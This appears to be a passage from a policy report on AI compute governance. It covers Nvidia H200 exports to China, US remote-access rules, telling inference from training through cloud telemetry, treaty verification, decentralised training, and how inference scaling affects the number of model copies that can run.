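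These conditions let approved buyers train models on the chips as well as run them. This matters because the H200 improves on the H20 mostly for training. *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips to China* describes the H200 as six times as powerful. Its TPP is 6.7 times the H20's, but its memory bandwidth is only 20 percent higher. The H20 would have been the better chip to sell if a government wanted to let Chinese companies run models while limiting their training.

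Few H200s had reached China by 14 July 2026, when Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). Quaggin's *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (2026) reports that Kessler's answer also covered Hong Kong.

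Sales then rose. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed data-centre products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. All were from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200, but Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) notes that Nvidia has not said how much of the revenue came from the H200. On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping these products to China and gave no reason.

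China's own restrictions are a likely reason Nvidia stopped shipping US-approved H200 chips there. Washington had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but Beijing withheld permission for large-scale imports. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* cites Reuters reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, while several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

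The count of 600,000 is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. If all those chips were part of the $2.4 billion, they would have cost $4,000 each, which an owner could earn back in 12 weeks by renting each chip out at $2 an hour. Either the count is too high or most of the chips reached Hong Kong through sales that Nvidia recorded elsewhere. If the count is right, the chips have nearly as much computing power as SpaceXAI used at the end of 2025, and US customers must have received at least 1.2 million H200s to meet the 50 percent condition.

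The United States also tightened its rules that week. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced controls on foreign data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). The rule took effect on 19 November. It also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except for buyers headquartered in the US, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

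The new limit on remote access is 12 million TPP, or about 750 H100s or H200s according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). TPP again fits training better than inference. Twelve million TPP of H20s would be about 5,000 chips, with more than five times the memory bandwidth of 750 H200s. H20s don't seem to count towards the limit, though, because it applies to chips in the 3A090 categories and the H20 is just outside them.

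The rule makes one distinction between kinds of inference. It exempts computing used only for commercial recommender systems, but Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that anything that generates text, images, software or other new content does not qualify. A Chinese online shop could therefore rent a large foreign cluster to choose which products to show, but its supplier would need a licence if the cluster also ran a shopping chatbot.

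Congress is still examining the earlier sales. House members held private interviews about H200 and H20 shipments on 1–3 December. EconoTimes' *Meeks Says Nvidia's Advanced-Chip Sales to China Face More Scrutiny in 2027* (2026) reports that the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee expects more questions in 2027.

### Chips built only for inference

In 2026 Nvidia announced a chip based on designs from Groq, a company that makes chips only for inference. Groq's designs store a model's parameters in SRAM, a fast memory on the processor itself, instead of in DRAM beside it. SRAM takes up much more space, so each chip holds only a small piece of a model and a provider needs many chips to run it.

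Suppose a chip of this kind performs 1,000 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second and reads half a gigabyte of SRAM at 100,000 gigabytes per second. These are round numbers, not Nvidia's specifications. Running Olmo would take 128 of these chips. Each could read its share of the parameters in 5 microseconds, so even if the chips worked one after another, the reading would take 0.64 milliseconds per token, compared with 13 milliseconds on an H200.

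The chip's TPP is 8,000, so it is in 3A090.a if its maker sells it for data centres. The TPP threshold covers it only because it is also fast at arithmetic. The memory limits don't cover it, because the January 2026 rule and 3A090.c count only DRAM, and this chip has none. With a TPP below 21,000 and no DRAM bandwidth, it would pass both performance tests for case-by-case review, despite reading its memory 15 times as fast as the 6,500 limit would allow for DRAM. It would still be ineligible if it was announced after 15 January 2026, because the rule also requires the chip to have been on sale in the United States by that date, whatever its memory.

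A designer could also do the opposite and combine very little arithmetic capacity with a lot of ordinary high-bandwidth memory. A chip with a TPP just under 1,600 is outside 3A090.a and 3A090.b, whatever its performance density. It could still perform about 200 trillion 8-bit operations a second, and with the H200's memory it could generate text for about 20 users at a time before arithmetic slowed it down. To control it, BIS would have to write to the manufacturer, as it did with the H20, or add memory bandwidth to the published thresholds.

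Separate rules cover chips that a Chinese company designs and a foreign factory makes. The factory must presume that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer falls under 3A090.a. It can overcome the presumption if the chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion for exports in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. The higher limit makes sense for ordinary AI chips, which are of little use for large models without such memory, but it makes less sense for chips designed to use SRAM instead. Half a gigabyte of SRAM needs about 24 billion transistors, at the usual six per bit, so a modest inference chip could fit under the 2027 limit. The November 2026 rule made this exception harder to use for some designers, depending on where they or their parent companies are based.

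### China's deployment strategy

These controls are aimed mainly at China, whose AI policy puts unusual weight on using models widely. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan, published in August 2025, sets targets for adoption in areas including industry, science, consumer products and public services. It aims for smart devices, agents and similar applications to reach more than 70 percent penetration by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030.

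These targets measure how widely AI is adopted, not how much computing it uses. A phone or a car that runs a small model counts towards them without using a data-centre chip, so China could meet much of the 2027 target with hardware that US rules barely restrict. Agents are harder to supply because they use large models to process long texts.

Demand for data-centre inference has grown. China's National Data Administration has reported that the country's models processed about 100 billion tokens a day at the start of 2024, more than 30 trillion in mid-2025 and more than 140 trillion in March 2026. The last figure is about 1.6 billion tokens a second, somewhat more than Google's total.

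Processing 140 trillion tokens a day would take roughly 350,000 H100s, or 2.3 million H20s, if the average token went through a model with 32 billion active parameters, like Kimi K2.6, on chips that averaged 30 percent of their peak 16-bit speed. Cached tokens and smaller models would reduce the number, while long contexts and slow decoding would raise it, perhaps several times over. Still, the 600,000 H200s reportedly held in Hong Kong would have added a lot to China's computing capacity. Beijing kept them out, which suggests it was willing to accept a shortage to help its own chip industry.

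Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that Huawei's Ascend 910C has made significant progress in both training and inference, and that buyers increasingly regard Huawei's designs as adequate for commercial use, though slower than Nvidia's. Chinese regulators considered letting companies import H200s only if they also bought domestic chips from Huawei or Cambricon. Domestic chips can enter the inference market more easily than the training market, because a provider can start with one model on a few servers. But text generation needs fast memory, which 3A090.c keeps from Chinese chip designers.

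Chinese developers complain of shortages. Justin Lin, then the technical lead for Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that serving customers took up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote a great deal to research. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the November rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. Both companies want more chips, so both men had a reason to stress the problem. Z.ai and MiniMax, by contrast, spent most of their 2025 compute budgets on research, according to their accounts, though other firms run many of their models.

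### The dispute over inference capacity

Supporters of controlling inference chips argue that the capacity to run models limits research as well as economic and military use. The link to research is well supported. In *FlashNext-RL*, generating practice answers for reinforcement learning used three-quarters of the chips. A company can also move chips between research and serving customers, as Anthropic does, so adding inference chips can free others for training. If Lin's description is right, inference demand at Alibaba already competes with research for chips.

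The military claim is weaker in its usual form. Limits on total capacity affect uses that need a lot of chips, but a government can give its military priority over civilian users. One Chinese internet company's 10,000 H200s could run Olmo 3 for a great many analysts. The controls might still matter for a military that wanted to run millions of agents at once, because those agents would compete with the whole civilian economy for chips. Nobody has published evidence of how much inference the Chinese military uses or wants.

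For economic use, controls on inference are better suited to keeping China behind than to denying it a particular capability. Better models and software let a country with a fixed stock of chips serve far more people each year at the previous year's quality, so the controls can't hold back a given level of capability for long. They can still keep Chinese companies from offering the newest and largest models as widely as their US competitors do.

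Critics object that the controls hit ordinary commerce. The companies that Washington approved for H200s run shopping, gaming and video services, and most of their inference has no obvious military purpose. BIS accepted part of this argument when it exempted recommender systems from the November rule. It's less clear whether the rule also hurts Nvidia. The investment bank Jefferies estimated that it could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, but Kress expects no effect on total revenue because other customers are waiting for chips, as The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports. If she is right, the controls for now mostly move chips from Chinese users to others, and Nvidia would lose revenue once the shortage ended.

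Critics also argue that controls speed up the development of domestic substitutes. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, made this argument for years, and Chinese companies did intensify work on their own chips after the first controls in 2022. But events in 2026 partly tested the argument. Washington eased the controls in January, and if they had been the main cause of substitution, Chinese companies should have returned to Nvidia. Instead, Beijing blocked most of the imports. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at CSET, said China had largely refused the chips even before Nvidia stopped shipping them.

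Critics can reply that Beijing had already learned from the earlier controls not to depend on US suppliers, and that easing the controls came too late. The two reversals of H20 policy in four months would have given it the same reason to avoid that dependence. This is plausible, and the timing of events doesn't rule it out. But it also suggests that selling more inference chips would no longer do much to slow China's chip industry, because Beijing can refuse them. Better estimates of Huawei's output would help to settle how far Chinese chips have replaced US ones, but even Epoch AI is cautious about its own figures for Huawei.

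Export controls are easier to evade for training a model than for serving it to a whole country. The Indian Express describes research that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese open-weight models suggesting that developers trained them on banned Blackwell chips. A single training run needs a limited number of chips for a few months, and a determined company can smuggle or rent them. Serving a country's daily demand takes hundreds of thousands of chips all year round, which is much harder to hide. Controls designed to limit training may therefore restrict China's ability to run models widely more than its ability to train them.

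## Can cloud providers and inspectors tell inference from training?

Owners can switch most data-centre chips between training and inference, so a rule that restricts only training, unlike an export control, has to be enforced after the buyer has the chips.

Chips switched from inference to training can pass regulatory compute thresholds within days or weeks. Suppose a company serves a chatbot from 100,000 H100s on one fast network. If it trained a model on them instead, at 30 percent of their peak 16-bit speed, they would perform about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a second. The training run would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over nine hours, the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ in four days and California's threshold of 10²⁶ in 39 days.

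*AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) notes that inference is more distributed than training, which makes many inference sites less suitable for training. But a popular chatbot can run in the same sort of large data centre as a training run, so finding the data centre doesn't show what its chips are doing.

### What a provider can see

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) explains that cloud companies already know a good deal about their customers' work. Their billing records show how many chips a customer rents, for how long, and how the chips are connected. Systems that monitor the hardware's health also record power use and network traffic. Providers normally can't inspect a customer's code or data, and Heim and colleagues don't want them to.

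Workload classification means inferring the type of work from these outside signals. A large pre-training run typically differs from a service for customers in several ways:

| Signal | Large pre-training run | Serving a model |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | tens of thousands on one fast network | many separate groups, each with a copy of the model |
| Duration | weeks or months, then it ends | as long as the service runs |
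| Traffic between servers | constant, in regular patterns | mostly within each group |
| Traffic with the outside | little | a stream of requests and answers |
| Power and chip activity | high and fairly steady | usually lower, varying with demand |

No single signal is decisive. A chip reading a long prompt can be nearly as busy as one in training, for instance.

A provider can rule out most customers with arithmetic before it classifies anything. Heim and colleagues call this compute accounting:

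most compute available = chips × peak FLOP/s × utilisation × seconds

If the result is below a legal threshold, the customer can't have crossed it on that provider's chips, whatever the work was. Heim and colleagues estimate that 10²⁶ FLOP would take around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34 percent utilisation. With the H100's 16-bit speed, this formula gives about 38,000, so a provider should start checking customers well below 60,000 chips. Very few customers rent even 38,000.

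For the remaining customers, Heim and colleagues suggest that the provider build a classifier using readings from jobs whose type it knows. The provider would then ask each large customer to declare what its chips are for, check the declaration against the classifier's result, and follow up where the two differ or the result is uncertain. The six commercial providers they interviewed often already collected the readings this requires, to improve their services.

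### How accurate classification is

The best-known accuracy figure, 95 percent, does not show how well classifiers can tell inference from training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes it as their accuracy at identifying training, but the paper's source, Heim and colleagues, reports it as the accuracy of telling AI workloads apart across ten model designs. Heim and colleagues also doubt that it would hold in a commercial data centre, because the researchers mostly ran the test jobs themselves on a few hardware set-ups. They add that even a 5 percent error rate may be too high if a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

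Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested this more directly in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. They ran 1,404 jobs on nine models of Nvidia chip: 867 training jobs, 352 inference jobs and 185 others, such as rendering and scientific simulation. Every second, they recorded nine readings that the chips already provide, including power, temperature, memory use and how busy the chip was. They then used a classifier made of 400 decision trees to label each 30-second stretch as training or not.

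The classifier was 98.2 percent accurate. It detected 98.9 percent of the training and wrongly flagged 3.1 percent of everything else. When it was trained on data from all the other chip models, it also classified ordinary jobs on a new chip model with more than 99 percent accuracy. Rahman and Tajdari think training is hard to hide because the extra operations it needs for each token use energy.

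They also disguised some of the training, using 20 families of methods. The classifier averaged 95 percent against families that were new to it, or 92 percent if the average includes disguises that exploited knowledge of its inner workings. It detected only 43 to 87 percent of the training disguised in that last way. It detected at least 99.6 percent of disguised training that ran on several chips at once, and large models need many chips.

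In practice, a larger share of alarms would be false than in the test, where more than half of the jobs were training. If a provider checked 10,000 jobs and only 100 were training, the classifier would, at the measured error rates, correctly flag 99 jobs and wrongly flag 303, so about three out of four alarms would be false. Watching each job for longer could help, as could checking only jobs large enough to matter.

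In 2024, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* listed protecting customers' privacy and recognizing deliberately disguised workloads as unsolved problems in workload classification. Rahman and Tajdari have made real progress on both, but at a small scale. Their jobs used at most eight chips and averaged about five chip-minutes, while a frontier training run uses tens of thousands of chips for months. Their method also assumes that nobody can falsify the readings. This assumption is reasonable when a cloud company monitors its own chips, but much less reasonable when an inspector relies on a computer that the inspected company or government controls.

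### Why reinforcement learning blurs the line

Pre-training differs clearly from serving a model to users, but reinforcement learning falls between the two, because most of its chips may be generating practice answers. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) describes INTELLECT-2, a project in which the company Prime Intellect used reinforcement learning to improve a model with 32 billion parameters. More than 800 computers generated attempts at problems, and this inference network used four times as much compute as the machines that did the training.

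A classifier that judged each chip separately might therefore label a fifth of the project's compute as training and four-fifths as inference. Those labels would be accurate for each chip, but they would understate the size of the training run fivefold, because the EU's rules also count the compute used to generate practice answers.

An observer who could see the whole system would have more evidence. The generating machines repeatedly need updated parameters, with each full set taking up 64 gigabytes, whereas a chatbot usually keeps the same parameters for weeks. The generating machines also send their answers to the training machines, not to the public. In their main results, Rahman and Tajdari do not test whether a classifier could use these differences reliably. Those results cover ordinary supervised training, fine-tuning and distributed training of models with up to 70 billion parameters,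 but no reinforcement learning.

Some cases would remain unclear even with perfect information about the hardware. When Qwen 3 32B generated answers for Olmo's preference tuning, the chips running it were doing ordinary inference. The answers became training data only because the Olmo team later used them to train its model. A regulator who wants to count such inference as training needs the developer's records, and outside signals can at best show whether the records are plausible.

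### What governments could ask of cloud companies

Heim and colleagues propose four roles for the companies that provide computing power:

- As securers, they protect models and customers' data from theft.
- As record keepers, they store information about who used how much compute.
- As verifiers, they check customers' identities and what customers report about their work.
- As enforcers, they limit or cut off access for customers who break the rules.

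Know-your-customer rules, which governments borrowed from banking, support all but the first. Banks have to identify their clients and examine risky ones more closely, sometimes by commissioning reports on who ultimately owns a company. Heim and colleagues think cloud companies could afford similar checks because so few customers rent enough chips to train a frontier model. Ansari describes a related proposal by Egan and Heim, in which a provider would add up each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning at set fractions of a legal threshold. The provider would not need to see any code or data.

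The United States began to build such a system in 2023. President Biden's executive order, since revoked, directed the Commerce Department to make cloud companies identify foreign customers and report those whose training runs crossed a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. It also required companies to report clusters that had fast enough networks and could perform more than 10²⁰ operations a second, which takes about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision.

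The remote-access rule of November 2026 again involves cloud companies, but it depends mainly on how much capacity a Chinese customer rents, not on whether the customer trains models. Its exemption for recommender systems does depend on use, which is harder to check from outside because a recommender and a chatbot can both be transformers doing inference. Rahman and Tajdari describe an earlier method, WAVE, that distinguished kinds of inference with 87 to 93 percent accuracy, but its measurements made the work at least 13 times slower. Providers will probably have to rely on customers' declarations and contracts.

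Cloud oversight works best when the provider is independent of the developer. That is largely true of OpenAI and Anthropic, but Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI rely mainly on chips that belong to their own companies. Heim and colleagues point out that such a company would be checking itself and have a reason to report falsely. They suggest whistleblower protections and direct inspections instead. Even an independent provider sees only its own share of a customer's work, so regulators would need providers to compare records. Some providers and customers might also move to countries with weaker rules, which is why Heim and colleagues consider international coordination essential.

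### Many small requests

Heim and colleagues designed these duties for customers who rent chips. The duties leave out companies that only sell access to finished models, although much of the world uses the largest models through such access. A cloud company that rents a cluster to a developer sees one customer, but that developer may be serving millions of people, along with other companies' software that sends requests automatically.

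Ansari considers this the main difficulty in applying know-your-customer rules to inference. Checks on training involve a few large customers who commit to long jobs, whereas inference consists of a huge number of small requests. Compute accounting can't identify the dangerous ones, since even the cybersecurity agent discussed earlier would use one H100 for only about three hours.

The company that runs the model could identify its users and keep records of what they ask. The large providers already do some of this. According to vendor documents that Ansari collected in May 2026, OpenAI keeps abuse-detection logs for 30 days by default, though approved customers can have their content left out. Google's standard period is 90 days.

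Requiring such records by law would intrude on privacy much more than workload classification does. Records of individual requests can contain medical questions, business plans and private conversations, whereas Rahman and Tajdari's nine readings reveal nothing about the text a model processes. Ansari compares monitoring these records to communications surveillance. He considers it unresolved whether privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation would permit monitoring detailed enough to enforce rules on inference. Several countries' laws may also apply to one request, because the user, provider, chip designer and data centre can each be in a different country.

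A regulator can learn whether chips are training or running a model without reading anyone's messages. It usually can't learn whether the inference is harmful, because most questions about misuse depend more on the content of the messages than on the amount of compute.

### Tools that exist, and whom they would stop

Ansari's *Beyond Training* assesses twenty mechanisms for governing inference. Fifteen rely on technology that at least one major provider already uses commercially, such as counting tokens, limiting how fast a customer can send requests, filtering outputs and suspending accounts. Two more could be ready in two or three years. Another two, including cryptographic proof that a particular model produced a particular answer, need substantial research. The last, governing inference by measuring the energy each request uses, is speculative.

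"In use" here means that the underlying technology exists, whether or not it would satisfy a regulator. Ansari therefore also rated each mechanism against different opponents. The table shows how many of the twenty mechanisms he considers adequate against each one.

| Opponent's resources | Against a user | Against the company or state running the model |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 13 | 9 |
| Medium | 6 | 2 |
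| High (state-level) | 3 | 0 |

He rates seventeen mechanisms inadequate and three partly effective against a state that runs its own models. This is unsurprising, since most of the mechanisms belong to a commercial platform, which a state with its own servers doesn't need. Anyone who runs an open-weight model at home doesn't need one either, but the readiness ratings don't cover that case.

The ratings are one researcher's judgement. A second person independently rated the readiness of only seven mechanisms and gave the same rating for five. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.74 with partial credit for near misses and 0.53 without it. With only seven cases, neither value is very informative. The broad result for state-level opponents is more trustworthy than any particular count, because it follows from who controls the servers.

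Ansari's hardware paper, published five months earlier, applies similar categories to twenty mechanisms that operate on chips, data centres and the supply chain. The mechanisms that are ready mostly involve administration or simple measurement: billing records, rough monitoring of power use, physical inspection, export controls and cutting off cloud customers. The least developed are those an international treaty would need most, including on-chip counters that record operations in a form an inspector could trust, and cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model. Ansari cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and that it would take another 4 years for enough chips to have them.

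### Limiting the connections between chips

A government could try to make chips that are good only for inference, instead of trying to detect training. One proposal would let a fixed group of chips, called a pod, communicate at full speed but limit each chip's traffic outside the pod to less than 1 gigabyte per second. The idea came from a BIS request for comment. Aarne and colleagues discuss it, and Kulp and colleagues at RAND describe a similar design.

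This reasoning holds for conventional training. Olmo 3's chips had to combine their results every five or six seconds on average, but sending a full set of corrections to the model's parameters over a single 1-gigabyte-per-second connection would take more than a minute.

A pod could still serve a very large model, such as Kimi K2.6 on a rack of 72 Blackwell chips. At 30 percent of its peak 16-bit speed, that rack would take about seven months to perform 10²⁴ FLOP and almost six years to perform 10²⁵.

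But chips with such a limit don't exist, and Ansari rates the idea as speculative. He found no published analysis of what limit would prevent frontier training while allowing legitimate scientific computing, which also connects many chips. He also cites a warning that the limit would become less useful as developers learn to train with less communication. The limit would also constrain reinforcement learning, the part of development that most resembles inference, much less than pre-training, because generating practice answers requires little communication between pods.

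### A treaty that permits inference

The distinction matters most for an international agreement. A draft agreement proposed by the research institute MIRI (Scher and colleagues, 2025) would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP and fine-tuning above 10²³ FLOP but allow inference. Rahman, who works at MIRI, and Tajdari acknowledge that the agreement would require a way to tell training from inference on monitored chips.

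Inspectors would first need to know where the chips are. A registry could give each advanced chip an identifier and track it from the factory until it is destroyed. Ansari considers this feasible in the near term, partly because few factories make such chips. Chips could also report their approximate location by responding to signals from several dozen trusted servers, since the response time limits how far away the chip can be. Brass and Aarne estimate that setting up and maintaining this system would cost less than $1 million over several years.

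Finding the chips would be easier than supervising them. The 100,000 H100s serving a chatbot could reach the draft's training limit in about nine hours and its fine-tuning limit in one. Monthly inspections would have little chance of catching this as it happened. Inspectors would need continuous readings, and hardware that governments on both sides trusted to protect those readings from tampering. That hardware is among the least developed in Ansari's survey. He argues that it need not be tamper-proof, as long as tampering leaves evidence. The International Atomic Energy Agency relies on the same principle when it monitors nuclear material.

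The treaty's definitions would matter as much as its instruments. If the practice answers a model generates during reinforcement learning counted as training, inspectors would have to track what developers did with the output of their inference chips. If they didn't count, a country could do most of the computing for a reinforcement-learning run as permitted inference. A higher limit would give inspectors more time, but it would also allow more capable models.

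### Could scattered chips be pooled?

Monitoring of large data centres would also fail if developers could train frontier models on chips scattered around the world. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes training across one company's far-apart data centres from community projects that train models over the internet.

Training across a company's own sites is the smaller problem for inspectors, because each site is still large. In *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, Epoch AI illustrates a 10-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, but expects developers to build single sites of several gigawatts first.

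Community projects could use much smaller sites, including people's homes, but upload speed is the obstacle. A typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits a second, so sending a full set of corrections for a model the size of Olmo 3 would take more than two hours. Researchers have greatly reduced the traffic by letting each computer work longer between exchanges and by compressing what it sends. With these methods, however, results get worse as more computers take part. In a December 2025 analysis, Epoch AI estimated by rough extrapolation that a run on 10,000 computers would need about six times as much compute as a centralised run to perform as well.

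Epoch AI nonetheless concludes that training at frontier scale over the internet is technically feasible, but doubts whether anyone could gather enough chips. The largest models trained this way had used about a thousandth of the compute of the largest centralised ones, and the largest active network was about 300 times slower than a frontier data centre. The compute used by these projects had been growing 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier training, and would catch up in about five and a half years if both rates continued.

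Epoch expects training over the internet to remain behind the frontier this decade. At its peak, Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, was fast enough for a training run of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. That is similar to the compute used for GPT-4's generation of models but well short of today's frontier. The equipment in Bitcoin's network is worth about $30 billion, enough to pay for a data centre that could train a frontier model, but its owners earn money by running it, whereas Folding@home relies on volunteers.

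Robots and cars are even less promising for training a frontier model. A million robots with Jetson Thors would in theory have plenty of arithmetic speed, but they would depend on wireless connections, and their owners want to use them for something else. Renting data-centre chips would be far easier.

At the speed Epoch measured in December 2025, the largest network of chips linked over the internet would need more than three years to perform 10²⁶ FLOP and about four months for 10²⁵, but only 13 days for 10²⁴. Scattered chips therefore pose little threat to a rule about frontier models, but they could already be used to exceed the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft. These networks can use consumer hardware, which monitoring proposals generally don't cover.

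## Should the total capacity to run models be governed?

MIRI's draft agreement would limit training but not inference. That is sensible if the danger comes from what a model can do, but some dangers also depend on how many copies are running. For example, a model that writes convincing scam messages would do far more harm if ten million copies each kept up a conversation with a different victim than if only one copy were running. Total inference capacity limits how much work AI systems can do at once, which is the main reason to consider governing it directly.

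### How many copies a million chips could run

A copy, in this sense, is one conversation or task in progress. Many copies share the same chips and the same stored parameters. Suppose a company has a million H100-equivalents, slightly more than OpenAI probably used for inference at the end of 2025, and runs a model with 100 billion active parameters:

- At 30 percent of their peak 16-bit speed, the chips perform 1 million × 990 trillion × 0.3, or about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s.
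- Each token takes 2 × 100 billion = 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP.
- The chips can therefore process about 1.5 billion tokens a second.
- If each copy writes 50 tokens a second, 30 million copies can run at once.

The estimate of 30 million copies is close to an upper bound for 16-bit arithmetic. Using 8-bit numbers would double it to 60 million. But the estimate generously assumes that chips achieve 30 percent of their peak speed. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* assumes between 5 and 30 percent for chips running models, and at 5 percent the estimate falls to 5 million copies.

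Memory lowers the number further when tasks are long, because a chip must re-read each copy's stored record of its text for every new token. The size of this record varies between models, but we assume 100 kilobytes per token of text. We also assume that an H100 achieves 30 percent of its peak memory bandwidth, or about 1,000 gigabytes per second. Each chip can then handle at most 20 gigabytes of these records while giving every copy 50 tokens a second.

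| Text each copy keeps in memory | Size of the record | Copies on a million H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 0.1 GB | 30 million (arithmetic is the limit) |
| 10,000 tokens | 1 GB | 20 million |
| 100,000 tokens | 10 GB | 2 million |

Even these figures are too high, because the chips must also fetch the parameters and read new prompts. Capacity also depends on the type of chip. By Epoch's index of agent capacity, a GB300 equals eight H200s, although it counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents. The same million H100-equivalents could therefore run about three times as many long-context agents on GB300s as on H200s.

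It is also hard to convert copies into an amount of human work. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's models generated about 19 trillion tokens a day in 2025, and compared this with human output in two ways. A person who thinks at 380 words a minute for eight hours produces about 240,000 tokens, so OpenAI's output would equal that of 80 million people. But GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour. By that measure, the output would equal the work of 2.4 to 24 million people.

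Epoch AI combined the two methods and estimated 7 million "digital workers", with a 90 percent interval of 400,000 to about 300 million. An older method, which divides the available computing by a guess at how much computing a human brain does, gives only about 100,000. These figures cover only tasks the models can already do, so they don't mean OpenAI could replace 7 million employees.

Seven million workers would add less than 1% to the world's workforce, but they would vastly expand AI research, since frontier developers employ only roughly 10,000 people. If models could do most of that research, a company could greatly speed up its progress by moving a fraction of its chips from serving customers to research. Inference capacity probably matters most in this case, though that depends on how much of the research models can do and on whether experiments, which also need chips, become the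 bottleneck.

### More computing per task, fewer copies

A developer that has just trained a frontier model can use the same chips to run it. Ord cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that those chips could run millions of copies. The number of copies determines how large an effect a new model can have on the day it is ready.

Ord argues that inference scaling would reduce this number. If a model needs 100 times as much computing for each task, the same chips can work on only a hundredth as many tasks. In the example, the number of copies would fall from 30 million to 300,000, or all 30 million would work at a hundredth of the speed.

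The first AI systems to match people at a job might then cost more than employing those people. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 could do an hour of a software engineer's work for $1 to $10, compared with $50 to $100 for the engineer. With 100 times as much inference, the same work would cost $100 to $1,000. Ord thinks an expensive first generation could be useful, because researchers could study the systems and governments could see demonstrations before the systems transformed the economy.

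How long this would last depends on how quickly models become cheaper. In *The Price of Progress* (2025), Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance has fallen 5- to 10-fold a year. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* (2026), a reply to Ord, uses a similar range and gives an example from FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve 27 percent of them. Eight months later, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, but its tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold.

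Prices also fall because chips improve, which does not help a company run more copies on the chips it already has. If better hardware accounts for a factor of 1.5 a year, the other improvements multiply the number of copies those chips can run by roughly 3 to 7 a year. At that rate, they would make up for Ord's hundredfold increase in two and a half to four years. If the number of chips also kept growing 3.3-fold a year, this would take less than two years.

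Ord's argument is therefore about the period just after a new capability appears. Falling prices don't refute it, but they do make the relief temporary. Epoch AI adds that the decline in prices might slow, because very small models may never be good agents and distilled models tend to do better on benchmarks than in real use.

It is also disputed whether the initial cost is rising. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially*, Ord points out that METR's well-known graphs of AI agents completing longer and longer tasks leave out what the agents cost to run. METR tests agents on tasks and measures the length of each task by how long a person would take. Ord sees moderate evidence that the hourly cost is rising exponentially at the frontier.

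Redwood Research, an AI safety group, came to the opposite conclusion. It calculated the ratio of an AI agent's cost to a person's cost for the same task, at the task length where each model succeeds half the time. This ratio did not increase from one frontier model to the next. When the analysis excluded runs that cost more than 1/32 of the human price, the length of task that models could complete still doubled about every three months.

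The disagreement depends partly on what counts as inference scaling. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and “larger tasks use more compute”* separates spending more compute on the same task from taking on a larger one. An agent that uses 100 times as many tokens to do 100 hours of work instead of one hour still does the same amount of work per token. If most of the growth in tokens per task comes from larger tasks, the chips will complete fewer tasks but just as much work, and Ord's hundredfold reduction will overstate the effect.

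### Stolen models, open models and unequal access

Ord also concludes that stealing a model's parameters would become less worthwhile if training stayed at about the level of GPT-5 while inference per task grew 100-fold, because the thief would still have to pay to run the model. A thief who rented 1,000 H100s at $2 an hour each would pay $48,000 a day and could run at most 30,000 copies of the model in the example. With 100 times as much inference per task, that would fall to 300 copies, far too few to compete with the developer.

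In the first version of *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Forethought, 2025), Ord argued that this would reduce the value of securing a model. He later said it would do so "somewhat" and made an exception for misuse that needs only a few good answers, such as help with a biological or chemical weapon, for which 300 copies are more than enough.

The argument is also weak when the thief is a government. A state with large data centres already has the chips but lacks the model. Protecting the parameters would matter less against criminals who want to run a rival service, but almost as much as before against the thieves with the most resources.

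The same applies to open-weight models. If a published model performs well only with a great deal of inference, its users have to pay for performance that pre-training would otherwise have given them for free. Ord expects such models to become less useful and less worrying, except for misuse that needs only a few tasks. Falling prices weaken this conclusion over time, since a smaller open-weight model may soon do the same work cheaply.

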